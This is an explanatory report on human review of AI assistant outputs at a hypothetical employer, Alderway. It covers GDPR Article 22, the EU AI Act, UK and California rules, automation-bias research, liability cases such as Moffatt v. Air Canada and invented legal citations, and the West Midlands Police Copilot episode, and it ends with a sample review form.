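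The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

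The judgment concerned two separate companies, so it doesn't settle how Article 22 applies when one department produces a recommendation and another approves it. But it suggests that a court will look at how much the recommendation determines the result. Suppose Alderway's assistant recommends whether to grant extended sick pay in 200 cases, and HR officers follow it in 198. That alone doesn't prove the officers approved recommendations without checking them, because the assistant might be right in nearly every case. But if 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the officers corrected at most two of the ten errors. An employer that can't show what the officers looked at would struggle to argue that their involvement was meaningful.

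The Commission proposed changing Article 22 in a separate package of amendments. The digital rights group EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to have dropped the change. The package is still not law. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* on 22 October 2026 that the Council had agreed its position but the Parliament had not yet agreed its own.

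#### The UK's 2025 Act

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". To judge whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can add detail through regulations.

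The new rules give UK employers more freedom to automate significant decisions, as long as they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. They would probably cover Alderway's sick pay decisions but might not cover a decision about a performance bonus.

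Policies can quickly fall out of date when the law changes. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), which investigates complaints about UK public services, approved its AI policy one day before the new Articles took effect. PHSO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026) therefore describes the old Article 22, with its general restriction to contract, law or consent. The policy's working definition of meaningful involvement is still useful. It requires a person to actively review the outcome and be able to change it.

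#### California's two sets of rules

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision about matters such as hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. They apply to for-profit businesses above certain size thresholds. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Covered businesses must notify people before using it, explain on request how it reached a decision, and in many cases let people opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

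A business falls outside these rules if a person is sufficiently involved. That person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. A supervisor who approves a list of dismissals without opening the employees' files would not qualify.

California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to systems that make employment decisions or help people make them. They also require employers to keep related records for four years. An employer can therefore leave the scope of the privacy rules by adding a reviewer and still be fully liable for discrimination.

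Under both versions of the GDPR, a decision with genuine human involvement falls outside the special rules on automated decisions. This gives employers a reason to add a person whether or not that person improves anything. The AI Act instead requires human involvement, which does not change the system's classification.

### What each rule expects of a reviewer

The table compares the rules on four things a reviewer needs. The GDPR itself mentions only "human intervention", so its row is based on guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, the group of EU data protection regulators.

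| Rule | Competence | Information | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence and training | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | To disregard, reverse or stop | "Necessary support", with no amount stated |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Enough to change the decision | All relevant data | To change the decision | Not stated |
| UK 2025 Act | Not stated separately | Not stated separately | Not stated separately | Not stated |
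| California privacy regulations | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | To make or change the decision | Not stated |

No rule sets a minimum review time, but reviewers need enough time to meet the other requirements. A reviewer who must clear 60 applications an hour has one minute for each, which is too little to read the output and analyse other relevant information. "Necessary support" in the AI Act could reasonably include enough time, and the word "meaningful" in the UK Act also suggests this, but an employer will have to decide how much time to allow and justify that decision.

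Macleod and Austin studied Caddy, an AI assistant for welfare advisers at a group of Citizens Advice offices in Greater Manchester. Drawing on that study, they argue in *Seeing the System* that a reviewer needs access to the sources and their dates, an understanding of the system's limits, and the power to reject or escalate an uncertain answer. The organisation also needs a record of what the reviewer saw and did.

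To demonstrate these conditions for the HR officers, Alderway would need evidence such as training records, the documents available at the time of each decision, and examples of officers rejecting a recommendation without needing anyone's permission. An organisation can't demonstrate the conditions just by naming someone in a chart.

### Whether oversight protects people

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require human input to be "meaningful". Green argued that all of them assume people can notice when an algorithm is wrong and correct it. After reviewing research on how people use algorithmic advice, Green concluded that people mostly can't do this.

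Green's second objection is that such policies can do harm. A government agency that promises human oversight may win approval for an algorithm it could not otherwise justify. When the algorithm fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake. Green would instead require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

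The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested the assumption in an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, described in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated by gender, while others used one designed to be fair.

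Participants followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made without AI were less biased by gender than those made with the discriminatory system, but they still reflected participants' own prejudices. In interviews afterwards, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

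The result is strong evidence against relying on individual reviewers to prevent discrimination. They may miss it partly because they can find a plausible reason for a single recommendation to reject a qualified woman. The pattern emerges only when someone compares the results for hundreds of men and women, which is a job for the organisation. A reviewer can, however, check a single policy answer against the correct page. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reviewers will miss every kind of error, and its result doesn't apply directly to Alderway's catch rate.

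Regulators have partly accepted the criticism. In 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates how EU institutions handle personal data, published a paper that challenges common assumptions about what human overseers can do and sets out conditions for effective oversight. The AI Act also treats oversight as one protection among several. High-risk systems must meet separate requirements for data quality, accuracy and record-keeping, and Article 14 aims oversight particularly at the risks that remain after the provider has met them. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's classification, so a company can't use one to avoid these other duties.

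That answers Green's second objection better than the first, because other safeguards don't make an overseer better at spotting errors. The Act's specific remedy is to make overseers aware of automation bias, but teaching the students in Skitka's study about it reduced only one of their two kinds of error.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises the Act for dividing responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider has to enable awareness of the bias, for example with an on-screen warning, but much of the cause may lie in the deployer's workplace. Only Alderway, as the deployer, can reduce a reviewer's caseload or stop a manager from complaining about overrides.

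Green's test is more useful for an employer, even outside government. Alderway should count a review as a safeguard only if it has evidence that its reviewers catch the relevant errors. Where they don't, it should restrict the assistant's use or correct the underlying problem. It must still appoint an overseer wherever the law requires one.

### Who answers for a wrong answer

Wrong answers can harm customers, job applicants and other outsiders, who will usually hold the employer responsible. The best-known chatbot case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. A customer asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. The airline refused his claim because its policy required customers to request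 the reduction before travelling.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. According to an analysis published by Mondaq, both arguments failed because the chatbot was part of the website, and the tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have trusted one page more than another. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

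The ruling is a weak precedent because the tribunal hears small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, even in Canada. The case also involved a customer, so it doesn't decide what an employer owes an employee who relies on an internal assistant. The Mondaq analysis raises the possibility that an employer could be liable, using the example of a chatbot that wrongly tells an employee that leave is unavailable. A court would probably ask ordinary questions about whether the employer took care, whether the employee reasonably relied on the answer and what loss followed. An employer that labels the assistant as its official HR tool would find it harder to argue that employees shouldn't have believed it.

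A chatbot can also create a legal problem without giving a wrong answer. If an employee tells Alderway's assistant "I need an adjustment for my disability" and it replies with an accurate summary of the policy, the employee may reasonably think they have made a request, but nobody in HR knows about it. Alderway should decide before launch which messages the assistant must pass to a person.

#### Invented citations in court

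Courts have had to divide responsibility more precisely when lawyers file documents containing cases that an AI tool invented. Three American decisions reached different results:

| Case | What happened | Who the court penalised |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | One lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the filing without checking the cases | Both lawyers and their firm, $5,000 jointly |
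| *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) | A lawyer sent an AI-assisted outline to a second firm, whose lawyers used it in a brief without checking it | Both firms, about $31,100, but no individual lawyer |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) | A partner added unchecked ChatGPT citations to two filings that colleagues also signed | Three lawyers, but not their firm |

In *Mata*, the court said that lawyers may use AI but must check what they file. It penalised the lawyers in the case partly because they had defended the invented cases after others questioned them. In *Lacey*, the lawyers at the second firm did not know that AI had produced the outline, and neither firm checked the citations before filing. Something similar can happen when Alderway's staff pass work to each other. In *Johnson*, the firm had warned its lawyers about AI and had a policy on its use, and the judge found that the firm had acted reasonably.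 She publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

These decisions depend on lawyers' personal duties to the court. Most employees have no such duties, including an Alderway buyer who repeats a wrong approval limit. Still, the cases show that someone who signs a document can be responsible for work another person did, and that a firm's precautions can affect whether it shares the penalty.

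The supplier is usually the hardest party to hold responsible for a wrong answer, because an employer's claim depends on its contract and many errors come from the employer's own documents. Legal 500 reports that, for high-risk systems, the July amendment requires written agreements with suppliers of AI models, tools and components. For an ordinary assistant, Alderway has to negotiate access to logs and notice of model changes itself.

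#### Managers disagree

There is little agreement within organisations about who should answer for AI errors. In 2026, researchers at the Wharton School surveyed more than 1,000 business leaders about consequential AI mistakes. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that about a quarter held the employee using the tool responsible, another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the supplier, and about as many were unsure.

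Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because a question about "AI mistakes" covers many kinds of failure. An employee who ignores a clear warning is in a different position from one who follows an outdated official page. But if three managers in the same company would each blame someone different for the same mistake, employees can't know in advance what they must check. The reported answers also leave out the content owner, who is often the only person able to fix the cause.

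### Why blame falls on the nearest person

When nobody has decided in advance who answers for errors, blame tends to fall on whoever touched the work last. Madeleine Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure even when the operator had little control over what happened. In her analogy, the operator protects the system and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

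One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a control room light showed only that the plant had sent a signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was shut and made decisions that worsened the accident, and much of the blame fell on them. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions that automation had given them little practice with. Both the pilots and the people who designed a system that depended on them at that moment made serious errors.

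Elish's point is that an investigation that stops at the operator's last action will miss earlier decisions that made the mistake likely, not that operators are never at fault. Meta may be right that further checks by its engineer would have prevented the data incident, but that does not explain why an agent could post unapproved advice or why one mistaken change exposed so much data.

A reviewer at Alderway could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the reviewer approves an answer that quotes a withdrawn policy, because the review screen shows the quotation but not its date. The log will record the reviewer's name and the time of approval, but not that someone left the date off the screen to save space. Macleod and Austin apply Elish's argument to this kind of review, where a person is visibly responsible but lacks the practical control needed to exercise that responsibility.

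### Putting the duties in writing

Alderway can reduce this problem by recording in advance who must do what. PHSO's policy, for example, makes the Ombudsman accountable for the outcomes of complaints, an AI Governance Board for responsible use of AI, and individual staff for their own use of AI tools. This is clearer than many organisations' policies, but it doesn't specify who is accountable when a caseworker uses an approved tool correctly and the tool's source is wrong.

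The EU's code of practice for companies that make the most powerful AI models offers a more detailed example. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that these companies must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't apply to an employer like Alderway, but the second requirement is worth copying because giving people a duty without the means to perform it recreates the problem that Elish described.

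Alderway's allocation might look like this:

| Who | Duty | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Check the cited source when the topic requires it, and report doubts | Access to the source and time to read it |
| Reviewer | Approve, correct, reject or escalate an answer | Source dates, relevant expertise and a manageable caseload |
| Manager | Make the decisions reserved for a person | Authority over the decision and the facts of the case |
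| Content owner | Keep the page correct and settle what the rule means | Power to change or withdraw the page |
| Assistant's product owner | Maintain the search, instructions and logs, and test after changes | Power to switch off a topic |
| Senior executive | Approve the assistant's uses and the remaining risk | Test results and a budget for review |
| Supplier | Give notice of changes and help to investigate faults | Contract terms that require both |

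Suppose the assistant tells an employee that she can carry over ten days' leave, when the limit fell to five in January. She opens the cited page, which also says ten, and books a holiday. She has done what Alderway required of her. If the content owner never updated the page, they have to explain why. If they did update it but the assistant was still searching an old copy, the product owner has to explain that. Either of them may show that they had asked for a faster update process and the executive had refused to pay for it.

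The table works only if its third column is accurate. A reviewer whose caseload doubles after a colleague leaves should be able to record that they can no longer check every source, and the executive should then have to reduce the work or accept the risk. Staff also need protection when they report their own mistakes, or the written duties will only make it easier to find someone to punish.

An internal document can settle who within Alderway has to act and explain, but Alderway remains answerable to everyone outside the company. Alderway can't use the document to pass its duties under the AI Act to a reviewer, or to tell an injured customer to claim against the content owner. It also can't assign responsibility to the assistant, even if the software has a name and a job title.

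## Designing a review that catches errors

Alderway's 1,000 weekly reviews cover 120 of the errors that staff missed, and Alderway assumes reviewers will catch half of them. Reviewers may catch far fewer if they have two minutes, read a confident answer and expect a colleague to check it again. The share they catch depends on when they see the AI's answer, what evidence appears beside it, how much time they have, who they are and how the screen labels the answer.

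### Judging before seeing the answer

People who have read a plausible answer tend to look for reasons to accept it. Reviewers who work out their own answer before reading the assistant's can compare the two and look again wherever they differ. Researchers call this step a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they can accept a suggestion.

The best-known early test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which 199 people saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after answering on their own, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

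| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but people still did much better when they never saw one. The three forcing designs had similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

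Forcing also made almost no difference to overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. That drop may be due to chance. If Alderway's reviewers had the same gains and losses, they would catch about 23 more of the 120 errors but change about 44 more of the 880 correct answers to wrong ones. They should do better, because they can look up the policy, whereas the participants had to judge from a photograph.

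Buçinca and colleagues also found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an employer that chooses a review screen based on staff preference could pick the wrong one.

Tests with language models have had mixed results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plans for writing tasks and the drafts based on them. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompt. The assumptions group accepted the fewest errors, significantly fewer than the "what if" group. But none of the prompts significantly reduced over-reliance compared with having no prompt. Participants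 also found the "what if" questions more helpful, even though they worked less well.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of the three forcing designs reduced bias from the AI's recommendations.

Reviewers who answer before seeing the AI's opinion may do worse when the AI is usually right. In *From Tool to Teammate*, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, though that difference could be due to chance. The trial didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, so it can't show which order better protects against bad advice.

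In the same trial, the physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system. Its analysis was supposed to be independent, but it seemed to follow their answers despite instructions to ignore them. An employer that wants two separate opinions should therefore keep the reviewer's answer out of the assistant's conversation.

Alderway should ask reviewers to write down their own answer, such as a notice period or approval limit, before the screen shows the AI's. They should do this when a current document settles the question and they can find that document without the assistant. For a long draft, this would mean doing the whole job twice, so the reviewer could instead list the points the draft must cover.

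### Checking a person's work after they have acted

Another way to put human judgement first is to let a person do the work and have the AI check it. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, does this with a program called AI Consult. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Each time the clinical officer completes a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the program sends the notes to a language model. A green tick means the model found no problems, and a yellow bell offers optional advice. A red alert interrupts the clinical officer, who must read it but can keep the original decision.

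*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the program across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it, though the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which supplied the model.

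It took Penda several attempts to make the program useful:

- In the first version, clinicians had to request a check, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.
- Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to change it.
- Early tests produced too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold to stop clinicians from ignoring alerts.

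At first, clinicians with the program left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as would have ended in red without it. After Penda made the software more reliable and began actively encouraging clinicians to use it, that share fell to 20%. An employer that judged the program by its first few weeks would have concluded it did very little.

Physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the last treatment check was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The colours were useful for deciding where to look first, but a green check was too weak as evidence of an error-free visit to justify skipping review.

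A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), found better decisions but no clear benefit to patients. It enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Experts were more likely to rate the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan as good when clinicians had the program. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate slightly favoured the AI, but the difference could still be due to chance.

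According to Epocrates, treatment failure was so rare that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest improvement. Individual cases can show how the program helps, but not how often. A clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the program led her to refer a child with a suspected heart defect whom she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

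The trial also found signs of under-reliance. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians had to acknowledge these alerts, but they followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in just 28.4%.

Alderway could use this arrangement for work that its staff already know how to do. An HR officer could draft a decision on sick pay, and the assistant could compare the draft with the policy before anyone sends it. The arrangement would not help an employee who asks the assistant a question because they don't know the answer.

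### Evidence beside the answer

Reviewers are more likely to check an answer if checking is easier than working it out from scratch. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when this was true. An explanation in the assistant's own words rarely makes checking that easy, because the reviewer still has to find the policy to know whether the explanation is true. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the assistant's reasoning made people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

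Alderway's review screen should show the relevant passage from the source, the date it took effect and whether a newer version exists. It should also link to the full page, because an exception may appear two paragraphs below the passage. The main drawback is that content owners have to keep dates and version labels accurate. If they don't, the screen will make a withdrawn policy look reliable.

A warning about a particular answer can also help. In their second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested what they call a behavioural nudge, a prompt that influences people without removing any choices. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for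 three cases.

Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, to give them realistic expectations, and an accuracy rating for each case, with a red, amber or green light. The researchers calculated each case's rating by averaging those from three language models of different families.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that physicians who saw two cues, a benchmark figure and a traffic light, scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is useful, given that planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the first trial, but the true effect could be very small. Because the same group saw both cues, the trial also can't show whether one or both made the difference.

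The traffic light depends on other models detecting the mistake, and models given the same outdated leave policy will probably all miss it. A green light would then make the reviewer less careful. Alderway should therefore base its warnings partly on facts that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as the age of the source, a missing citation or a recent change to the policy.

### Time and fatigue

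Alderway's £5 per review pays for ten minutes if a reviewer costs £30 an hour. At that pace, 1,000 reviews a week take about 167 hours, or roughly 28 hours for each of six reviewers. If two of them are away and the others work the same hours, each review gets less than seven minutes.

Alderway could respond by reviewing every answer more quickly or by reviewing fewer answers carefully. At ten minutes each, four people can review about 667 of the 1,000 answers. If errors were spread evenly through the queue, those answers would include 80 of the 120 errors, and a 50% catch rate would stop 40. Reviewing all 1,000 quickly is better only if reviewers still catch more than a third of the errors (40 ÷ 120). If the riskiest answers come first in the queue, the careful reviews will stop more than 40 errors, so the quick reviews would need a higher catch rate to do better.

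Reviewers may also become less attentive because most of the answers they see are correct. Each of the six reviewers handles around 33 answers a day, and about one in eight contains an error that staff have missed, so each reviewer should find about four. After a morning without finding an error, a reviewer can easily assume the next answer is correct too. Penda had a different problem, in which too many unhelpful alerts gave clinicians a reason to ignore them all.

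There is little evidence on how quickly reviewers of AI answers tire. Most experiments on review design last an hour or less, so they can't show how reviewers perform after several weeks of the same work. In the meantime, Alderway can limit the daily queue, alternate reviewing with other tasks and record the time spent on each answer. When reviewers run out of time, staff should be able to see that the remaining answers are unreviewed. Serious-tier answers should wait until someone can check them.

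### Who reviews

Experience helps protect reviewers from wrong suggestions, but a moderate amount may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of moderately experienced radiologists from 81.3% to 24.8%, almost as large a fall as among inexperienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that training gave strong protection, but this was in a simulation with only 20 residents (doctors in specialist training).

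Specialist reviewers cost more, so Alderway needs to know where they are worth using. Suppose a general reviewer costs £5 per answer and catches 50% of errors, while a specialist costs £10 and catches 80%. If 12% of answers in a queue contain an error, 100 specialist reviews cost £500 more than 100 general reviews and catch 3.6 more errors (100 × 0.12 × 0.3), or about £139 per additional error caught. Paying that much is reasonable for a supplier contract but probably not for a question about parking permits.

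The employee who asked the question is usually a poor choice as the only reviewer, because they lacked the knowledge to answer it themselves and may be in a hurry to use the answer. Someone else can approve answers before staff use them, as supervisors do at Citizens Advice.

### How the screen labels the author

Reviewers can assess the same draft differently depending on who they think wrote it. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. About a week later, the managers could take part in an experiment, and the researchers analysed results from 813 of them.

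Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. HR managers checked job descriptions, and finance managers checked budgets. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had produced the drafts, others that the author was "ALEX-3", an AI employee they supervised, and the rest that it was Alex, a human employee. Within each field, the documents were the same regardless of the stated author.

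Across all managers, the label had no detectable effect. The picture was different among those whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts:

| Managers with AI agents on their organisation's charts | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Error-catching score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | Down 0.07, or 16% |
| Requested a further review | 50% | Up 22 points, or 44% |
| Share of responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | Down 9 points |
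| Share of responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | Up 8 points |

The error-catching score combines the share of errors that managers found with the share of their flags that were right, so it isn't a catch rate. Requests for further review had a cost, so managers who made one gained money if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost money if they had caught most of them. When requests were free, 98% of managers with the "AI tool" label made one.

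Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers treat a tool's output as their own work but treat an employee's draft as someone else's responsibility. The human label did not produce the same pattern, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain it. But the affected subgroup was small, perhaps 60 managers for each label, and the paper is a preliminary draft. Firms that put AI on their org charts differ from other firms in many ways, although the researchers found no sign that company size, industry or managers' own use of AI explained the result.

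Avoiding the label has no drawback, so Alderway doesn't need stronger evidence to act. Its review screen should say "Draft produced by an AI tool. Nobody has checked it." and should not give the assistant a human name or job title. After a review, the draft's label should name the reviewer, the document they checked and the date, because "verified" on its own is too vague.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

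A second reviewer catches fewer errors if they relax because someone has already checked the answer. If two reviewers each miss half the errors and work independently, together they miss 25% (0.5 × 0.5). If the second relaxes and misses 80%, together they miss 40% (0.5 × 0.8).

| Alderway's 120 errors | Missed by both | Extra errors caught by the second reviewer | Cost of each, at £5 per review |
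|---|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer misses 50% | 30 | 30 | £167 |
| Second reviewer misses 80% | 48 | 12 | £417 |

The first reviewer may relax too. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. If each reviewer expects the other to find the mistakes and misses 70% of them, the pair misses 49%, so Alderway pays two people for almost the same result as one careful person.

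In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) tested whether people check an automated system less when they believe someone else is checking it too. The 36 participants, nearly all students, worked in a simulated chemical plant, where one of their several tasks was to check an automated system against the raw data. Half worked alone, and the others believed that a partner was checking the same system. Out of 144 opportunities, those working alone made an average of 112 full checks, and those who believed they had a partner made 85.

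Together, the two members of a pair checked 125 of the 144 items, not significantly more than one person working alone. If both had worked as hard as the people working alone, and independently of each other, they would have checked about 137. Cymek and colleagues also found that checking declined over the 48 minutes among people with a partner but rose slightly among those working alone. The decline seems to have been caused by sharing the task rather than by its length.

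Cymek's later work, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), measured missed failures as well as checks. People who shared the task found 25% fewer failures than those working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they worked about as hard as those working alone, and the pair did better than one person. Telling reviewers that Alderway will measure their individual results could therefore restore much of the value of a second review.

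People may also relax when their partner is a machine. The Psychologist describes an experiment by Cymek and colleagues in which 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Of five defects that a robot had missed, students who thought they were working with the robot found an average of 3.3, while those working alone found 4.2, according to Talking Logistics' *"Social Loafing" in Human-Robot Teams* (2023). An "AI-checked" mark on an answer could have the same effect on a human reviewer.

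Two reviewers who read the same wrong page aren't independent, however hard they work. When Alderway does need a second opinion, the second reviewer should check something different and shouldn't see the first reviewer's verdict. For example, one person could compare a contract summary with the contract while the other asks the contracts team whether anyone has amended the contract.

### How false claims passed through West Midlands Police

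In October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on sports events, decided to exclude Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters from a football match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended this, mainly because of its account of disorder at the team's 2024 match in Amsterdam. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, traces some of the force's key claims to a query to Microsoft Copilot.

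| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 October 2025 | The officer in command of the operation recommends that the safety group review whether away fans should attend |
| 9 October | The group's chair asks the police for a clearer rationale |
| 10 October | The commander replies with claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search |
| 16 October | The group decides to exclude the fans |
| 24 October | The group meets again and receives a police paper with more false claims, including a match against West Ham that never took place |
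| 1 December | The chief constable tells MPs that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping" and denies that it came from an AI search |
| 6 January 2026 | He tells MPs that the force does not use AI and that the match came from a Google search |
| 12 January | He writes to MPs to say that it came from Copilot |

Several people had a chance to catch the false claims, but each seems to have relied on the one before. The commander signed the letter, the safety group accepted the recommendation, and senior officers repeated inaccurate claims about Amsterdam to Parliament. The elected police commissioner reviewed the force's information about Amsterdam and at first raised no concerns. Reports by the Amsterdam mayor and a Dutch inspectorate contradicted the police account, and anyone could have checked whether West Ham had played Maccabi Tel Aviv.

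The AI error was only part of the failure. Two days before sending the first letter in which the Home Affairs Committee identifies AI material, the commander had recommended reviewing the fans' attendance. The fictitious West Ham match entered the record only after the group had decided to exclude the fans. The chief inspector of constabulary found that confirmation bias had led the force to favour information that supported its existing view. The Committee agreed, and found that the force had emphasised the risk from the visiting fans and played down threats against them.

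Banning Copilot would have prevented the invented match, but many of the force's mistakes had nothing to do with AI. An officer's notes of a crucial conversation with the Dutch police were destroyed. The chief constable later admitted that a claim that 5,000 officers were deployed in Amsterdam was a "professional assumption". The force also failed to consult Birmingham's Jewish community before the decision, so it missed people who might have challenged its account.

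The Committee saw evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that the chief constable did not know about it at first. It concluded that he had not intentionally misled MPs. But others in the force knew by the time he gave evidence in January, and the Committee criticised him for not finding out. Reviewers can't look for AI errors if colleagues hide their use of AI, so a review form should record where each important claim came from.

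### A review form

On the form below, the reviewer finds the rule before reading the AI's answer. The form's checks on details follow the Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs*, which tells staff to verify names, dates, figures, laws, policies, quotations and citations. It also warns that links may be outdated or broken, or may lead to unrelated material. In the example, an Alderway manager has asked how much notice to give before ending a cleaning contract.

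| | The reviewer records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Before seeing the answer** | | |
| 1 | What the employee needs to decide or do | When to give notice |
| 2 | The current document that settles it, and its date | Contract amendment, 2 March 2026 |
| 3 | What it requires, including any exceptions | 90 days, by letter |
| **After seeing the answer** | | |
| 4 | Whether the answer agrees with line 3 | No, it gives 30 days |
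| 5 | Whether the sources support every name, date, figure, rule and quotation | The cited contract is real, but the amendment replaced this term |
| 6 | Anything important that the answer leaves out | Notice must be by letter |
| 7 | Whether the answer fits this person or case | Yes, the amendment covers this site |
| 8 | Where any other claims came from, including other AI tools | None |
| **Decision** | | |
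| 9 | Approve, correct, reject or escalate, with the reason | Correct to 90 days, by letter |
| 10 | Reviewer's name, time spent and anything left unchecked | J. Shah, 9 minutes, nothing |

The software should hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has completed the first three lines. A reviewer who can't find a document for line 2 should escalate the question instead of relying on the assistant's source. For routine answers, lines 2, 3, 4 and 9 may be enough, because a long form encourages people to tick every box without reading.

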